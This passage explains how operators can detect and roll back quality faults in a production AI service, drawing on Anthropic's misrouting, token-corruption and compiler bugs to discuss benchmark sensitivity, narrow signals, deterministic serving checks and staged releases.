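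A benchmark might miss such faults partly because its sample is too small. The routing error affected 0.8% of requests at first. If every answer to those requests had been wrong, an accuracy of 90% would have fallen to 89.3%, and detecting that drop with two independent samples would take about 28,000 prompts in each. A benchmark that bypasses the production router wouldn't trigger the error at all. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

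The 0.8% figure also does not reflect how unevenly the harm was spread. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong kind of server, later requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Monitoring should therefore count affected users as well as affected requests.

A narrow signal can be much more sensitive to faults than average accuracy. If Thai characters normally appear in one English answer in a million, three cases in 10,000 answers almost certainly indicate a fault. Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. Other useful signals that don't require knowing the correct answer include tool calls that fail to parse, answers that hit the length limit, and repeated requests from the same user.

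Deterministic serving could also help operators detect faults. An operator could send one prompt with a fixed seed at many batch sizes and compare the outputs. On a batch-invariant server, a single mismatch reveals a fault, so the operator doesn't need thousands of graded answers. The compiler fault appeared only at certain batch sizes, so this test would have had a good chance of exposing it.

Monitoring needs a plan for what happens next. A cautious release has four steps:

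1. Send a small share of traffic to the new version and keep the old one running.
2. Compare the two versions over the same hours, so that changes in what users ask affect both.
3. Return to the old version if a signal crosses a limit chosen in advance.
4. Look for the cause afterwards.

The limit has to allow for repeated checks. An operator who runs an independent 5% test every hour has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm each day. With a stricter limit, the operator gets fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real fault. If a service gets a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, collecting 1,800 graded answers from that version takes a little over four hours.

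The order of the last two steps matters because diagnosis can be slow. Anthropic reversed the token-corruption change on 2 September, eight days after releasing it. It also reversed the change that triggered the compiler fault, even for Claude Sonnet 4, where its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. The routing error lasted longer, from 5 August until the first fix on 4 September.

When changes overlap, it is harder to know which one to reverse. Each of Anthropic's faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and the company had no clear way to connect user reports to its recent changes. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers didn't immediately suspect that day's routine change to load balancing. Releasing changes one at a time, and recording when each reached which servers, would make it easier to trace user reports to a change.

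Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting when engineers could read users' conversations, so reports that users chose to submit were especially valuable. A rollback can't undo the wrong answers people have already received, and it doesn't help if users' requests changed rather than the software.
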